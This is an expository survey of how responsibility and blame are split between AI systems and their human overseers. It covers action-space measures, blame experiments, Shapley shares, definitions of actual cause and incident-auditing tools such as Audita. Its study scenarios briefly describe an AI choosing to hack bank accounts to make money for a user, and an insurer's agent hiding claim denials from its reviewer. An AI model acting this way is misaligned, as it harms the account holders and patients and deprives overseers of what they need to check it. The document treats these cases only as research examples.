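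In their example, a robot makes a U-turn across a pedestrian's path, and the pedestrian slows down to make room. Both are expected to keep their speed and direction. The robot's turn makes the pedestrian's feasible space 30% smaller, so the robot scores 0.3. The pedestrian's slowing makes the robot's space 10% larger, so the pedestrian scores −0.1, which George and colleagues call being courteous. A score of 1 would mean the robot had left the pedestrian no way to avoid a collision.

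The robot's score doesn't depend on what the pedestrian then does. This is attractive for oversight, because a badly restricted set of options is equally bad whether or not the overseer copes with it. Each option also counts for more when there are few, so removing one of two scores 0.5, while removing one of six scores 0.17.

Applying the measure to an overseer requires two choices. The first is what to expect of the AI. If the insurer's agent should show the reviewer every denial, then hiding one removes the only option that could help the patient, and the agent scores 1. If it should show only doubtful denials, then hiding one it rates with high confidence is expected and scores 0. The second choice is what counts as feasible, which George and colleagues leave open. A reviewer with 48 seconds can always click "reject", so on a simple count they have lost no options. The measure deliberately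 leaves out knowledge, so it will miss any crumple zone in which the overseer has every option but cannot tell which one to choose.

The measure also fails when two parties block the same options, which is the old problem of backup causes. If two robots both drive at a pedestrian standing between them, removing either robot leaves the other, so each scores 0 although the pedestrian has nowhere to go. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) fixes this by replacing the behaviour of the whole group at once, which gives the two robots a joint score close to 1. It then ranks the group's members in tiers, placing any member whose influence depends on another's below that other member.

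### Six buttons or one

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how restricting overseers' options affects their own sense of responsibility. In the study, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of flights that ran into trouble, such as strong wind or a failed camera. Six possible actions then appeared, including flying higher and landing immediately, and the person had seven seconds to choose. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left six, four, two or only one selectable and greyed out the rest. People could also refuse to choose any.

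*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024) reports the same experiment more fully. In the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI never greyed out that action. In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash. Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

Those who had only one selectable action felt clearly less responsible than the others. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups either. According to the abstract, ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions.

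The feasible action measure doesn't predict this pattern. If we count selectable buttons, the AI's restriction scores 0.33 for the group with four actions, 0.67 for the group with two and 0.83 for the group with one, so felt responsibility should have fallen gradually. If we count only actions that would have saved the drone, the restriction scores 0 for everyone, since the AI never removed a useful action. People seem to have responded to whether they had any choice.

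These ratings measure how responsible people felt, not how responsible they were. On the last flight nobody could have saved the drone, so everyone's degree of responsibility for the crash was 0, however many buttons they had. But the groups with a choice had good reason to think they had simply picked the wrong action, because on every earlier flight one of the six had worked. Relative to that belief, their degree of blame was well above 0.

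The earlier flights may also explain part of the result. The people with one action had saved almost every drone by pressing the only button available. The others had often chosen wrongly and crashed, so they were used to causing crashes. The experiment can't separate the effect of having no choice on the last flight from that of a nearly perfect record over the previous nine. It also used inexperienced volunteers and a fictional drone, and its questions didn't cover the organisation that would have employed them.

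Because two options felt like six, a deployer could remove most of the dangerous actions without making its overseers feel like bystanders. But it could also easily abuse this finding by adding a useless button to a screen with only one real option. Its overseers might then feel responsible for crashes they could not have prevented. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". One was the option to refuse every action, which could never save the drone and which people chose in fewer than 2% of decisions.

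In the drone experiment, people performed measurably better only when the AI left them no choice, which raises the question of what they contributed. But that AI was perfect by design. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested an imperfect one in a game where 1,600 people fought forest fires by choosing which burning square to put out next. The AI scored the squares and let the player pick only from those with scores close to the best. At the most effective level of narrowing, players did about 30% better than people playing without help and 2.3% better than the AI playing alone.

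Although this is only a game and 2.3% is a small margin, the players contributed something the AI could not, even after it had ruled out many of their options. A player who picks a poor square when a better one is available can fairly be asked why. If the AI has greyed out the better square, that question should be put to whoever decided how far to narrow the choice.

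## Do people assign blame as the formulas do?

Psychologists have tested whether people's judgments of blame follow the formulas, mostly using Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. A person's degree of responsibility is lower the more other things would have had to change for that person's action to decide the outcome. In simple team games, people's judgments rise and fall with this measure, but they also depend on factors it leaves out, such as who was indispensable and whether one of the team is a machine.

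### Judging the members of a team

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, describe an earlier experiment in which participants in teams of four each estimated the number of triangles in a complicated figure, then rated every member's responsibility for the result. In one version, the team won if anybody got the exact number. People gave a successful player less credit when more teammates had also succeeded, as the formula predicts. In another version, the team lost if anybody was out by more than two. People blamed a player more for being out by four than for being out by three, although either mistake was enough to lose and the formula gives both the same score.

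Credit might fall in this way simply because people divide a fixed amount equally among everyone who succeeded. A second experiment tested that explanation with a team that needed both C and D to succeed, plus at least one of A and B. Suppose A and two others fail. An equal split gives A a third of the blame whoever the other two are. The formula gives A a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if C succeeded, because only D's result has to change for A's to become decisive. If B succeeded, the results of B, C and D would all have to change, so A's degree is 1/4. People blamed A more when C had succeeded than when B had, so they were not just dividing a fixed amount equally. This gives some support to philosophers who deny that blame comes in a fixed amount.

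Lagnado and colleagues then ran a new experiment, in which 40 people judged contestants in a game show, to separate two influences on their ratings. *Pivotality* is how close a player's result came to deciding the outcome, which the degree of responsibility measures. *Criticality* is how important the player's success seemed before anyone played. Participants' ratings of criticality closely followed a rule that gives a player 1 if the team cannot win without them and 1/n if success by any one of n players is enough.

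Both influences mattered. Among players who were equally critical, average responsibility ratings rose from 48 to 58 to 82 out of 100 as the degree of responsibility rose from 1/3 to 1/2 to 1. Among players with the same degree of 1/2, people gave 66 to one whom the team had needed and 25 to one of three interchangeable players. The best model was a weighted average,

rating = a + w × criticality + (1 − w) × degree of responsibility

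where a is a constant and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on criticality. Its predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.90, compared with 0.77 for the degree of responsibility alone.

This only weakly supports the particular fraction 1/(k + 1). A plain but-for test, which gives 0 to anyone who was not decisive, reached 0.74 alone and 0.89 when combined with criticality. Participants also rated how critical each player was before rating responsibility, which may have encouraged them to use criticality in their responsibility ratings.

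In some cases, people ranked players in the opposite order from the formula. When four players all fail, the formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1 if any one of them could have completed the task, but only 1/4 if the task required all of them to succeed. People held a player more responsible in the second case.

The claims case has the same structure when the insurer adds a second reviewer. If both reviewers must reject a denial to stop it, and both approve it, each has a degree of 1/2 and a criticality of 1. If either could have stopped it alone, each has a degree of 1 and a criticality of 1/2. The weighted model then gives, leaving out the constant,

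Both must reject: w × 1 + (1 − w) × ½ = ½ + w/2

Either can stop it: w × ½ + (1 − w) × 1 = 1 − w/2

The first figure is larger whenever w is above 1/2, and Lagnado and colleagues found that people gave criticality the greater weight in cases like this. So although an insurer that requires two rejections halves each reviewer's degree of responsibility, the public may blame each reviewer more than under the safer rule.

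*Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants held group members more responsible if they could influence other members, and more responsible still if they knew they could. The basic model of the claims case, Y = A × H, can't reflect this, because in it the reviewer's approval doesn't depend on anything the agent or the insurer does. If the same pattern holds for organisations, we would expect people to give the insurer more of the blame when they learn that it set the workload and knew how this would affect the reviewer's checks.

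### Letting the AI drive

An experiment on shared driving is closer to oversight. In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 participants 16 simulated commutes in which a person and an AI driving assistant arrived late at the person's workplace. The person knew which roads were closed, the AI knew where traffic was heavy, and neither knew about accidents. At a random moment, the AI asked the person which of them should drive from then on. Participants then rated how responsible the person and the AI each were for the late arrival, on separate scales from 0 to 100.

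The commutes came in pairs. The person and the AI did the same things in both commutes of a pair, but the opposite decision about who should drive would have prevented the late arrival in only one of them. The difference was due to traffic that the person did not know about.

Two of the formulas make different predictions for these pairs. The degree of responsibility depends on what would really have happened, so it should be much higher when the opposite decision would have worked. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness depends on what the person could expect, so it should be the same in both commutes. On average, participants rated the person 6.5 points higher when the opposite decision would have worked (95% interval −0.8 to 13.8). This is much closer to the blameworthiness prediction of no difference.

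Participants also gave the person a higher rating when the decision was poor given what the person knew. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled these ratings using how promising the opposite decision had looked and whether it would have worked. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings of the person, compared with 0.38 for a model based only on how long the person had driven. On answers left out of the fitting, a model using only how promising the opposite decision had looked did almost as well as the full model. A model using only whether that decision would have worked did worst of the six compared.

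Ratings of the AI, by contrast, hardly changed with the quality of the person's decision. The best predictor was how long the AI had driven, with a correlation of 0.96, although these ratings did not vary much between commutes. The degree of responsibility ignores how much of the work each party did, but people apparently consider this, at least when judging a machine. On average, they still held the person more responsible than the AI.

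Participants also differed a lot in ways the average ratings don't show. The driving-time model best predicted ratings of the person for 21 of the 50 participants, while the full model did so for only three. A formula can therefore fit the average rating well without describing how most individuals judge. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) reports that another recent comparison, by Saxena and others, found no formal measure that consistently matched human judgments.

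### Working with an AI instead of a colleague

Other experiments measure who gets the blame without testing a formula. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 1,801 people in four studies to imagine a two-member team that processed bank loans. Either both members were human or one was an AI. An audit found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but the story did not say which member had made it. Participants divided the responsibility with sliders running from 0 (the partner was fully responsible) to 100 (the participant, or the employee in the story, was fully responsible).

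The human's share was larger with an AI partner every time:

| Study | Whose share, and for what | Human partner | AI partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Participant's own, discrimination | 41 | 48 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee's, falsified finances | 51 | 65 | 0.71 |
| 2 | An employee's, misnumbered files | 54 | 65 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Participant's own, unaffordable loans | 48 | 59 | 0.52 |
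| 4 (601 people) | Participant's own, discrimination | 45 | 56 | 0.46 |
| 4 | An employee's, discrimination | 55 | 64 | 0.40 |

The effect size d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

These results show that people blame a human with an AI partner more than a human with a human partner. They do not necessarily blame the human more than the AI. In the first study, participants paired with an AI gave themselves 48 and the AI 52. Their answers also varied more than those of participants paired with a colleague, which suggests less agreement about how to treat an AI partner.

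Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to *perceived autonomy*, the belief that the human was freer than the AI to choose what to do. In the second study, this belief statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points that an AI partner added to the employee's share. But participants answered the questions about autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have been justifying an answer they had already given. The data did not support two rival explanations, that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people blame an AI less because they think it lacks a mind.

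The slider may explain part of the effect. It forces the two shares to add up to 100, so any responsibility that a participant withholds from the AI has to go to the human. Someone who thinks software cannot be morally responsible will move the marker towards the human without thinking that the human behaved any worse. Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the right answer, because the story gives no reason to suspect either member more than the other. That is reasonable if the question is who probably made the mistake. But if the question is who deserves blame, and an AI can't deserve any, the human doesn't necessarily deserve the AI's half, and the slider doesn't let participants leave that half unassigned.

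### The same act by a human and by an AI

Separate ratings avoid this problem. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in Britain and the United States a scenario involving a user, an AI and hacked bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each party had caused the losses, how well it could have foreseen them and how much blame it deserved. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without each party.

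In the first of five studies, the user only asked the AI to make money, and the AI chose to do it by hacking. The 50 participants gave the AI 78 for blame and the user 45. In the second study, about 160 people gave more blame to whichever party had chosen the hacking. When the user explicitly ordered it, blame averaged 87 for the user and 47 for the AI, a gap of 0.96 standard deviations. When the AI chose it, blame averaged 74 for the AI and 50 for the user, a gap of 0.48 standard deviations.

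The answers about the explicit order also directly test the but-for idea. Participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user (24) as without the AI (22), so the degree of responsibility would be the same for both. Yet they gave the user 82 for causing the losses and the AI 62, a gap of 20 points, and the gap in blame was twice as large.

The third study swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Combining it with the second gives the average blame for a human and an AI in the same position:

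| What the party did | Blame if human | Blame if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 87 | 57 |
| Hacked accounts because ordered to | 87 | 47 |
| Asked only for money to be made | 50 | 26 |
| Chose hacking as the way to make it | 94 | 74 |

In every row, the human gets 20 to 40 points more blame than the AI for the same conduct. But an AI that chooses a crime still gets more blame than a human who innocently asks it to make money. Carro and Lagnado, like Nyilasy and colleagues, suspect that autonomy explains the human's extra blame. A person can refuse a criminal order, but people may assume that an AI will comply.

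The last two studies varied who else was in the story. When a developer had skipped safety tests or ignored their results, participants rated the developer as a major cause of the losses. Mentioning the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected those of the AI. The user's ratings fell more in the version where the AI chose the hacking, even though that version also said that the user had left the AI unsupervised, which should have made the user look worse.

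More surprisingly, participants blamed the user less when the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, even though the user's conduct was the same and the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. These comparisons, like those in the table, are between groups recruited for different studies. The later groups were seven to nine years older on average, so the exact sizes of these differences are less certain than those within each study.

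### Why the results conflict

Earlier research is just as divided. Carro and Lagnado cite studies in which people blamed self-driving vehicles more than the humans involved, a healthcare study that found little difference, and a farming study in which people blamed a robot less than a person or a company for the same decision. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Awad and others, which found that people blame drivers more than their automated cars when both make mistakes.

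Whether both the human and the AI made mistakes probably explains much of the difference between these findings. When only the AI did wrong, as in the story where it turned an innocent request into a crime, people blamed the AI more. When both did wrong, people blamed the human more. A study of faulty software and a study of careless drivers can therefore have opposite results without contradicting each other.

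Some of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Nyilasy and colleagues compare a human who has an AI partner with one who has a human partner, while most of the other studies compare the human with the AI. Both effects occurred in Nyilasy and colleagues' first study, where people gave the AI slightly more than half the responsibility but took more themselves than people with a human partner did.

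The word "responsible" can also mean either causing something or deserving blame for it, so researchers who ask only about "responsibility" can't tell which a participant has in mind. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which people held AI driving assistants partly responsible for successes and failures, yet still considered them only tools. They did not hold navigation instruments without AI responsible in this way. The two views of the assistants are compatible if participants meant that the assistant helped cause the result. In Carro and Lagnado's study, participants rated the AI that obeyed a criminal order 62 as a cause but only 47 for blame, while the user's two ratings were almost the same.

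None of these experiments closely matches the claims case. In most of Carro and Lagnado's stories the human acts before the AI, and in the role-swapped ones the human acts on the AI's instructions. In the claims case, the reviewer acts after the agent, to check its work. Nyilasy and colleagues leave open who made the mistake, but in the claims case the agent makes it and the reviewer fails to catch it. The human in the driving experiment can overrule an AI, but makes one decision per trip, while the reviewer makes one every 48 seconds. The results suggest that people would blame the reviewer more than the agent if they thought both had made mistakes, and would blame the reviewer less if the story also mentioned the insurer that set the workload. A news report that left out the insurer might therefore help create a moral crumple zone, even if its account of the reviewer were accurate.

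### What a mismatch proves

When a formula and popular judgment disagree, either may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. A correlation alone cannot show which, so one has to look at what causes the disagreement and ask whether anyone would defend it.

The effect of describing the AI as two parts is hard to defend. A user who asks an AI to make money doesn't become less blameworthy because the AI's planner and tools are separate programs. A formula that reproduced this effect would fit people's answers better but would be a worse guide to blame.

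Criticality is harder to dismiss, because a reviewer who knows that a patient can be saved only if both reviewers do their jobs has a strong reason to be careful, even before anyone knows what the other will do. Yet a reviewer's degree of responsibility falls if the other reviewer also fails. People seem to recognise something here that the formula misses, which resembles the role responsibility of someone whose job is to prevent a harm.

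The extra blame for humans is partly justified. If an AI cannot deserve blame, people should assign it less blame than a human who does the same thing. But participants also rated the human as more of a cause, giving a human 84 and an AI 62 on causation for carrying out the same order to hack. A human may be less likely to obey than an AI, in which case it makes sense to give the human's choice more weight. Otherwise, judgments of blame probably influenced the causation ratings, and a causal formula should not reproduce that effect.

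Elish argues that the press and the public blame operators too much. If she is right, a formula that predicted public opinion perfectly would also assign operators too much blame. A moral crumple zone is the difference between the blame an overseer gets and the blame the overseer deserves. If a researcher adjusts a formula until it matches the blame people assign, and then treats its output as the blame they ought to assign, the formula cannot be used to detect a crumple zone, because this difference will be zero in every case.

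People's judgments still matter. Chockler and Halpern's examples of voters and marksmen are persuasive only because readers share certain intuitions about them, and nobody knows how to test a theory of blame without such judgments. But Lagnado and colleagues describe the structural approach as aiming to match people's considered judgments, and a quick rating in an online survey may not be one. A judgment that people would keep after learning how much time the overseer had, and who set the workload, should count for more.

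Lagnado and colleagues discuss a real inquest that offers an example of more considered judgment. Three police marksmen had shot a London barrister who was aiming a gun at officers, and the post-mortem found that each of the three wounds could have killed him. By Chockler and Halpern's formula, each marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1/3, and the barrister's own act has a degree of 1. The inquest found that the marksmen had fired lawfully, so causing the death did not make them guilty of it. The jury also criticised the police for not considering letting the barrister's wife or a close friend talk to him, but decided that none of the police's failings had contributed to his death. His family and friends disputed that last finding, and the point of disagreement was clear because the inquest had treated causation and fault as separate questions.

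Popular judgments are also worth predicting, even when they are unfair. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, so a lawyer advising an overseer needs to know what jurors are likely to think. The lawyer could predict the verdict with the formula that best fits jurors' judgments, and still use a different formula to argue that the verdict would be wrong.

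A direct test for crumple zones would vary how much harm the overseer could have prevented and measure whether blame changes with it. Participants could read about the reviewer who watches television all day and approves every denial unread. In one version, the reviewer has time to check only 40 of the 300 denials carefully, enough for a diligent person to stop about 11% of the wrong ones. In the other, the reviewer has time to check all 300, enough to stop 80%. If participants blamed the reviewer equally for the untreated patients in both versions, they would be ignoring the reviewer's actual control. Researchers could detect this without matching any formula to the participants' rating scale. They would need to ask about blame for what happened to the patients rather than about the reviewer's character, because the reviewer is equally lazy in both versions.

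## How far does the result depend on the model and the records?

In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed a user less for a crime when the story described the AI as two parts instead of one, even though the user had done the same thing. The Shapley value can have the same flaw, because counting the AI as two parties can reduce the user's share. Two investigators who agree on what happened and apply the same formula correctly can still get different numbers if they choose different parties, definitions of a cause or starting points for the story.

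### Counting the parties

Suppose n parties contributed to a harm and each could have prevented it alone. Whoever joins the group first adds the group's whole value, and everyone who joins later adds nothing. Each party comes first in 1/n of the joining orders, so each gets a share of 1/n.

In the claims case, that gives the reviewer and the agent 1/2 each. Suppose an investigator instead describes the agent as two models, one that reads the file and one that writes the recommendation, and either could have prevented the wrong denial by working properly. There are then three parties, and the reviewer's share falls to 1/3.

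The change can also go the other way. Suppose the agent recommends denial whenever either of two models favours it, and both wrongly did. Correcting only one model would not have changed the recommendation. The reviewer now adds the whole value in two-thirds of the orders, those in which at least one model has not yet joined.

| Description of the agent | Reviewer's share | Agent's total share | Reviewer's degree of responsibility |
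|---|---|---|---|
| One system | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two models, correcting either is enough | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Two models, both need correcting | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The reviewer's degree of responsibility stays at 1 because rejecting the denial would have been enough in every row.

One remedy is to treat everything that one organisation answers for as a single party, which works if one developer built both models. If the insurer bought them from two companies, the reviewer's share still depends on that purchasing decision.

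Grouping events by party can also make the degree of responsibility depend on how the plan divides tasks. Alechina and colleagues give a team member a degree of m/k, where m is the number of events in the cause that the member controlled and k is the size of the cause plus the number of frozen variables. If two people each skip one of two necessary tasks, each gets 1/2. If the plan splits the second person's task in two, that person gets 2/3 and the other gets 1/3.

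### Which definition of cause?

The choice of definition matters most when people and machines react to one another. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study such interactions as sequences of decisions in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. They propose two requirements for any definition of a cause. Both involve the *contingency*, the other actions that one fixes while testing a candidate cause.

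*Counterfactual eligibility* allows an action to be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the imagined scenario. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. He poisons it at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. If we change only his first action, he poisons the water at the second chance and the victim still dies. The but-for test therefore identifies the cause as an odd pair of actions, poisoning the water at the first chance and *not* poisoning it at the second. Counterfactual eligibility excludes the second action because he left the water alone after seeing that it was poisoned, and in the imagined scenario he would have seen clean water.

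*Actual cause-witness minimality* requires that a cause and its contingency contain no smaller combination that is enough to establish causation. In the second example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the water or the wine. The assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard picks the water and the victim dies. Halpern's revised definition makes the bodyguard's choice a cause, because we may hold the poison in the wine fixed and imagine the antidote there too. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have switched drinks. The poisoning is a cause on its own, so the requirement excludes the bodyguard's choice.

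An overseer could be in the bodyguard's position without anyone intending harm. Suppose the reviewer can check one of two queues each day, and scheduling software sends new denials to the other queue to avoid delays. A wrong denial goes through unchecked. Under the revised definition, the reviewer's choice of queue has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because the reviewer would have checked the denial carefully if they had chosen the other queue and the software had not rerouted the denial. Under the stricter requirements, the degree is 0. That seems right to me, because no choice of queue would have helped the patient.

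To see how often the requirements matter, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic simulated a card game between two teams of two. They took 250 games that one team failed to win and calculated how responsible each of its two players was. In games where the pair made 12 moves in total, the revised definition wrongly counted two or more moves as parts of causes at least half the time. Correcting such violations changed the two players' degrees by a combined total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the responsibility formula. (The most the total could change is 200%, if both players went from no responsibility to full responsibility or back.)

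These are the largest changes in any game, not typical ones. With Chockler and Halpern's formula, correcting for the second requirement changed the degrees in only one of the 250 games, although that formula seemed the most sensitive to violations of the first requirement. The definition can therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment doesn't show that it usually does.

The result also depends on how one counts the causes. In one drawn game, Triantafyllou and colleagues found 19 ways that different moves would have won. Counting each cause once put most of the responsibility on the first player, while counting every alternative move and contingency put most of it on the second, who had more ways to win.

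They also found a perverse incentive in Chockler and Halpern's formula. An assassin who would have tried again gets a degree of 1/2, while one who would have given up after the first attempt gets 1. Their own formulas ignore an agent's later actions when counting the contingency, so both assassins get 1.

Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful. Even the range of values a model allows can affect what counts as a cause. In his river example, the threshold is 80 kilograms, and one company dumps 100 kilograms while another dumps 60. Under the original definition, the smaller polluter is a cause only if the larger one could have dumped some amount between 21 and 79 kilograms instead. If the modeller allows the larger polluter only 0 or 100, the smaller one is not a cause.

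### Where the model starts

In a causal model, only endogenous variables can be causes. The basic model of the claims case treats the reviewer's workload as one of the outside circumstances that determine H. The insurer therefore gets no degree of responsibility for setting that workload, rather than a degree of 0, and someone who reads only the results may not notice that the insurer is missing.

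We can start the model earlier by adding a variable S, which is 1 if the insurer allows 48 seconds per recommendation and 0 if it allows 12 minutes. Suppose a careful check would have caught a wrong denial, and the reviewer would have used the extra time to check carefully. Then H = S, and the harm depends on the insurer's decision, which has a degree of responsibility of 1. The reviewer's approval still has a degree of 1 as well.

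A model of the Tempe crash that begins six seconds before impact includes the driver and the software, while one that begins five months before impact also includes Uber's decision to remove the second crew member.

An analysis can always start further back, since founding the insurance company was presumably a but-for cause of every wrong denial. A sensible rule is to start early enough to include whatever determined what the overseer could see, what they could do and how long they had, because the overseer would rely on these facts in their defence.

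### Recording and re-running an incident

Ordinary logs often lack the facts needed for a causal model. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, gives the example of an agent transcript that contains the same payment instruction twice. The transcript usually can't show whether the agent paid twice or one payment was recorded twice. In the claims case, a log of the reviewer clicking "approve" does not show whether they had read the file.

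No log can record what someone would have done if given the chance. In one of Alechina and colleagues' examples, a worker can't start his task because a colleague has skipped an earlier one. The colleague also skips a later one, and the plan fails. If the blocked worker would have done his task, his degree of responsibility is 0. If he would have skipped it, his degree is 1/3. Alechina and colleagues suggest assuming that people were willing unless there is evidence against it. This assumption would also protect a reviewer from blame for a denial they never saw because the agent didn't flag it.

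Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a system that keeps better records and uses them to grade responsibility. It works as follows:

1. Every AI agent, robot controller and human supervisor signs each message, lists the earlier messages it acts on and states the effect it should have. The system seals the messages in a record that makes later changes detectable.
2. After an incident, an investigator defines the harm, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita traces the messages that led to it and drops commands that never took effect.
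3. Audita looks for causes under Halpern's revised definition and grades each one 1/(|X| + |W|). Each party gets the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause.
4. It re-runs the incident with the suspected cause changed and the frozen messages as they were. It reports the cause only if the harm becomes less likely by a set margin.
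5. It checks each party's conduct against a register of duties. A party is *culpable* only if it both broke a duty and was a cause.

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of language models solving school maths problems, with deliberately added faults. They also built *CulpaBench*, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot incidents whose structures come from 42 public accident records. They measured error by adding up the differences between the reported degrees and the correct ones:

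| Method | Error on maths problems | Error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Audita, with access to the correct maths answers | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita, without the correct maths answers | 0.159 | not reported |
| Audita, without the duty check | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Language model as judge (best version on CulpaBench) | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The 0.000 is less impressive than it looks because Du and Chen derived the correct degrees from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. It shows that the software calculates what the theory implies, but it doesn't show that the theory is fair. The Shapley value does badly partly because it measures something else.

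A test on 300 accidents that were nobody's fault is more informative. Audita assigned no blame in any of them, while the language models named a culprit every time, even when the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

Audita's advantage depends on re-running incidents. On 184 logs from another benchmark, where re-running is impossible, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models acting as judges. Du and Chen have not yet tried Audita on physical robots or on systems in commercial use.

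### Who writes the duties?

One model in the maths group had a registered duty to combine the answers of three others properly. In 138 of 145 failures, the combining model and a model that had made a mistake were joint causes. Similarly, once overseers have a duty to catch errors, they will be among the causes of almost every error that gets through.

Culpability depends on how the register words the duty. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the finding on culpability reversed in 69.8% of incidents.

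In the claims case, a reviewer who carefully checks 40 denials a day and approves the rest unread lets through 2.68 wrong denials on average, 2.60 of them unread. The reviewer is culpable for those 2.60 if the register requires a careful check of every denial, but for none if it requires only 40 careful checks. An insurer could therefore use Audita to make the reviewer a moral crumple zone by writing an impossible duty into the register, even though every step of the calculation would be correct.

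Sardianos and colleagues avoid a combined finding of this kind. Their HANSARD, which is a design rather than a working system, reports three things separately:

- *Cause*: which events the harm depended on.
- *Responsibility*: each agent's Shapley share of the harm.
- *Accountability*: which people or organisations the agents acted for, what they could foresee and whether they could have intervened.

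HANSARD is meant to provide evidence and measurements but never a verdict. Du and Chen also want courts and insurers to treat Audita's output as one input to their own judgment, but "culpable" sounds like a verdict. HANSARD would suit the reviewer better because it separates cause from accountability. The approval would appear under cause and the 48-second limit under accountability.

### Does 1/(k + 1) survive?

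The two papers also differ on Chockler and Halpern's formula, 1/(k + 1). Du and Chen say that their grade, 1/(|X| + |W|), recovers it under Halpern's revised definition. Sardianos and colleagues say that the formula no longer applies, because k counts variables moved away from their actual values and the revised definition doesn't allow such moves. They therefore report the number of frozen variables, but not as a degree of responsibility.

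Sardianos and colleagues are right about the original formula. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) read k the same way in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*. But Halpern replaced the formula when he revised the definition, and Du and Chen use his replacement, as does *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026). The revised definition therefore still gives a degree of responsibility, although, as with Suzy's throw, it isn't always equal to the old one.

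*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) gives another version, 1/(N + 1), where N is the size of the smallest contingency. If a denial is stopped only when two reviewers both reject it, and both instead approve it, nothing needs freezing and N is 0. This version therefore gives the pair of approvals a degree of 1, while Halpern's replacement gives each approval 1/2. Anyone comparing degrees from different papers needs to check what each formula counts.

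### How hard is the calculation?

An exact method may have to try every combination of variables, and each extra variable doubles the number of combinations. Audita can handle about eight candidate causes in one second. If each extra candidate doubles the time, 20 candidates would take over an hour and 30 about seven weeks.

Recent methods ease the limit but do not remove it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents the first method guaranteed to find every actual cause and nothing else. It is practical for models of up to 15 variables. When Urbaniak and colleagues limited an exact search to an hour on cheap hardware, it became infeasible as their models grew.

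The difficulty of calculating the degree also depends on the definition and the structure of the model. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014) shows that the problem is in a harder class under Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition than under their original one, even if every variable is yes or no. But Alechina and colleagues prove that the calculation is fast under the revised definition when every step is necessary and has no backup, as in the claims case, where Y = A × H. If there are backups but no step can undo another, the problem is *NP-complete*, so no known method is fast in every case.

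A single denial is easy to analyse, but an incident involving hundreds of agent actions may not be. An investigator would have to either leave some actions out, which is another modelling choice, or accept an estimate.

Urbaniak and colleagues test a cause in many randomly chosen settings and average the results, instead of searching for the one setting that shows the dependence best. The average can give less weight to freak events. For example, if someone drops a match far from a petrol station and it starts a fire there only by lighting a passing squirrel's tail, the match can score lower than one dropped beside a pump. But sampling can miss a real dependence that appears in very few settings, and the analyst has to decide how likely each setting is.

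### What nobody can re-run

To repeat an incident exactly, Du and Chen need to use the same model and random seeds and process one run at a time. Processing several runs together changes how the computer rounds numbers. If a closed model runs on its developer's servers, Du and Chen can only repeat the run many times and estimate how much the risk of harm falls.

If the developer has updated the model since the incident, even that estimate may be about the wrong model. Sardianos and colleagues think investigators should then make no causal claim. Jarmak recommends saving the model's original outputs, which lets an investigator replay everything up to the step they want to change. But simulating what would have happened after that step may still require the old model.

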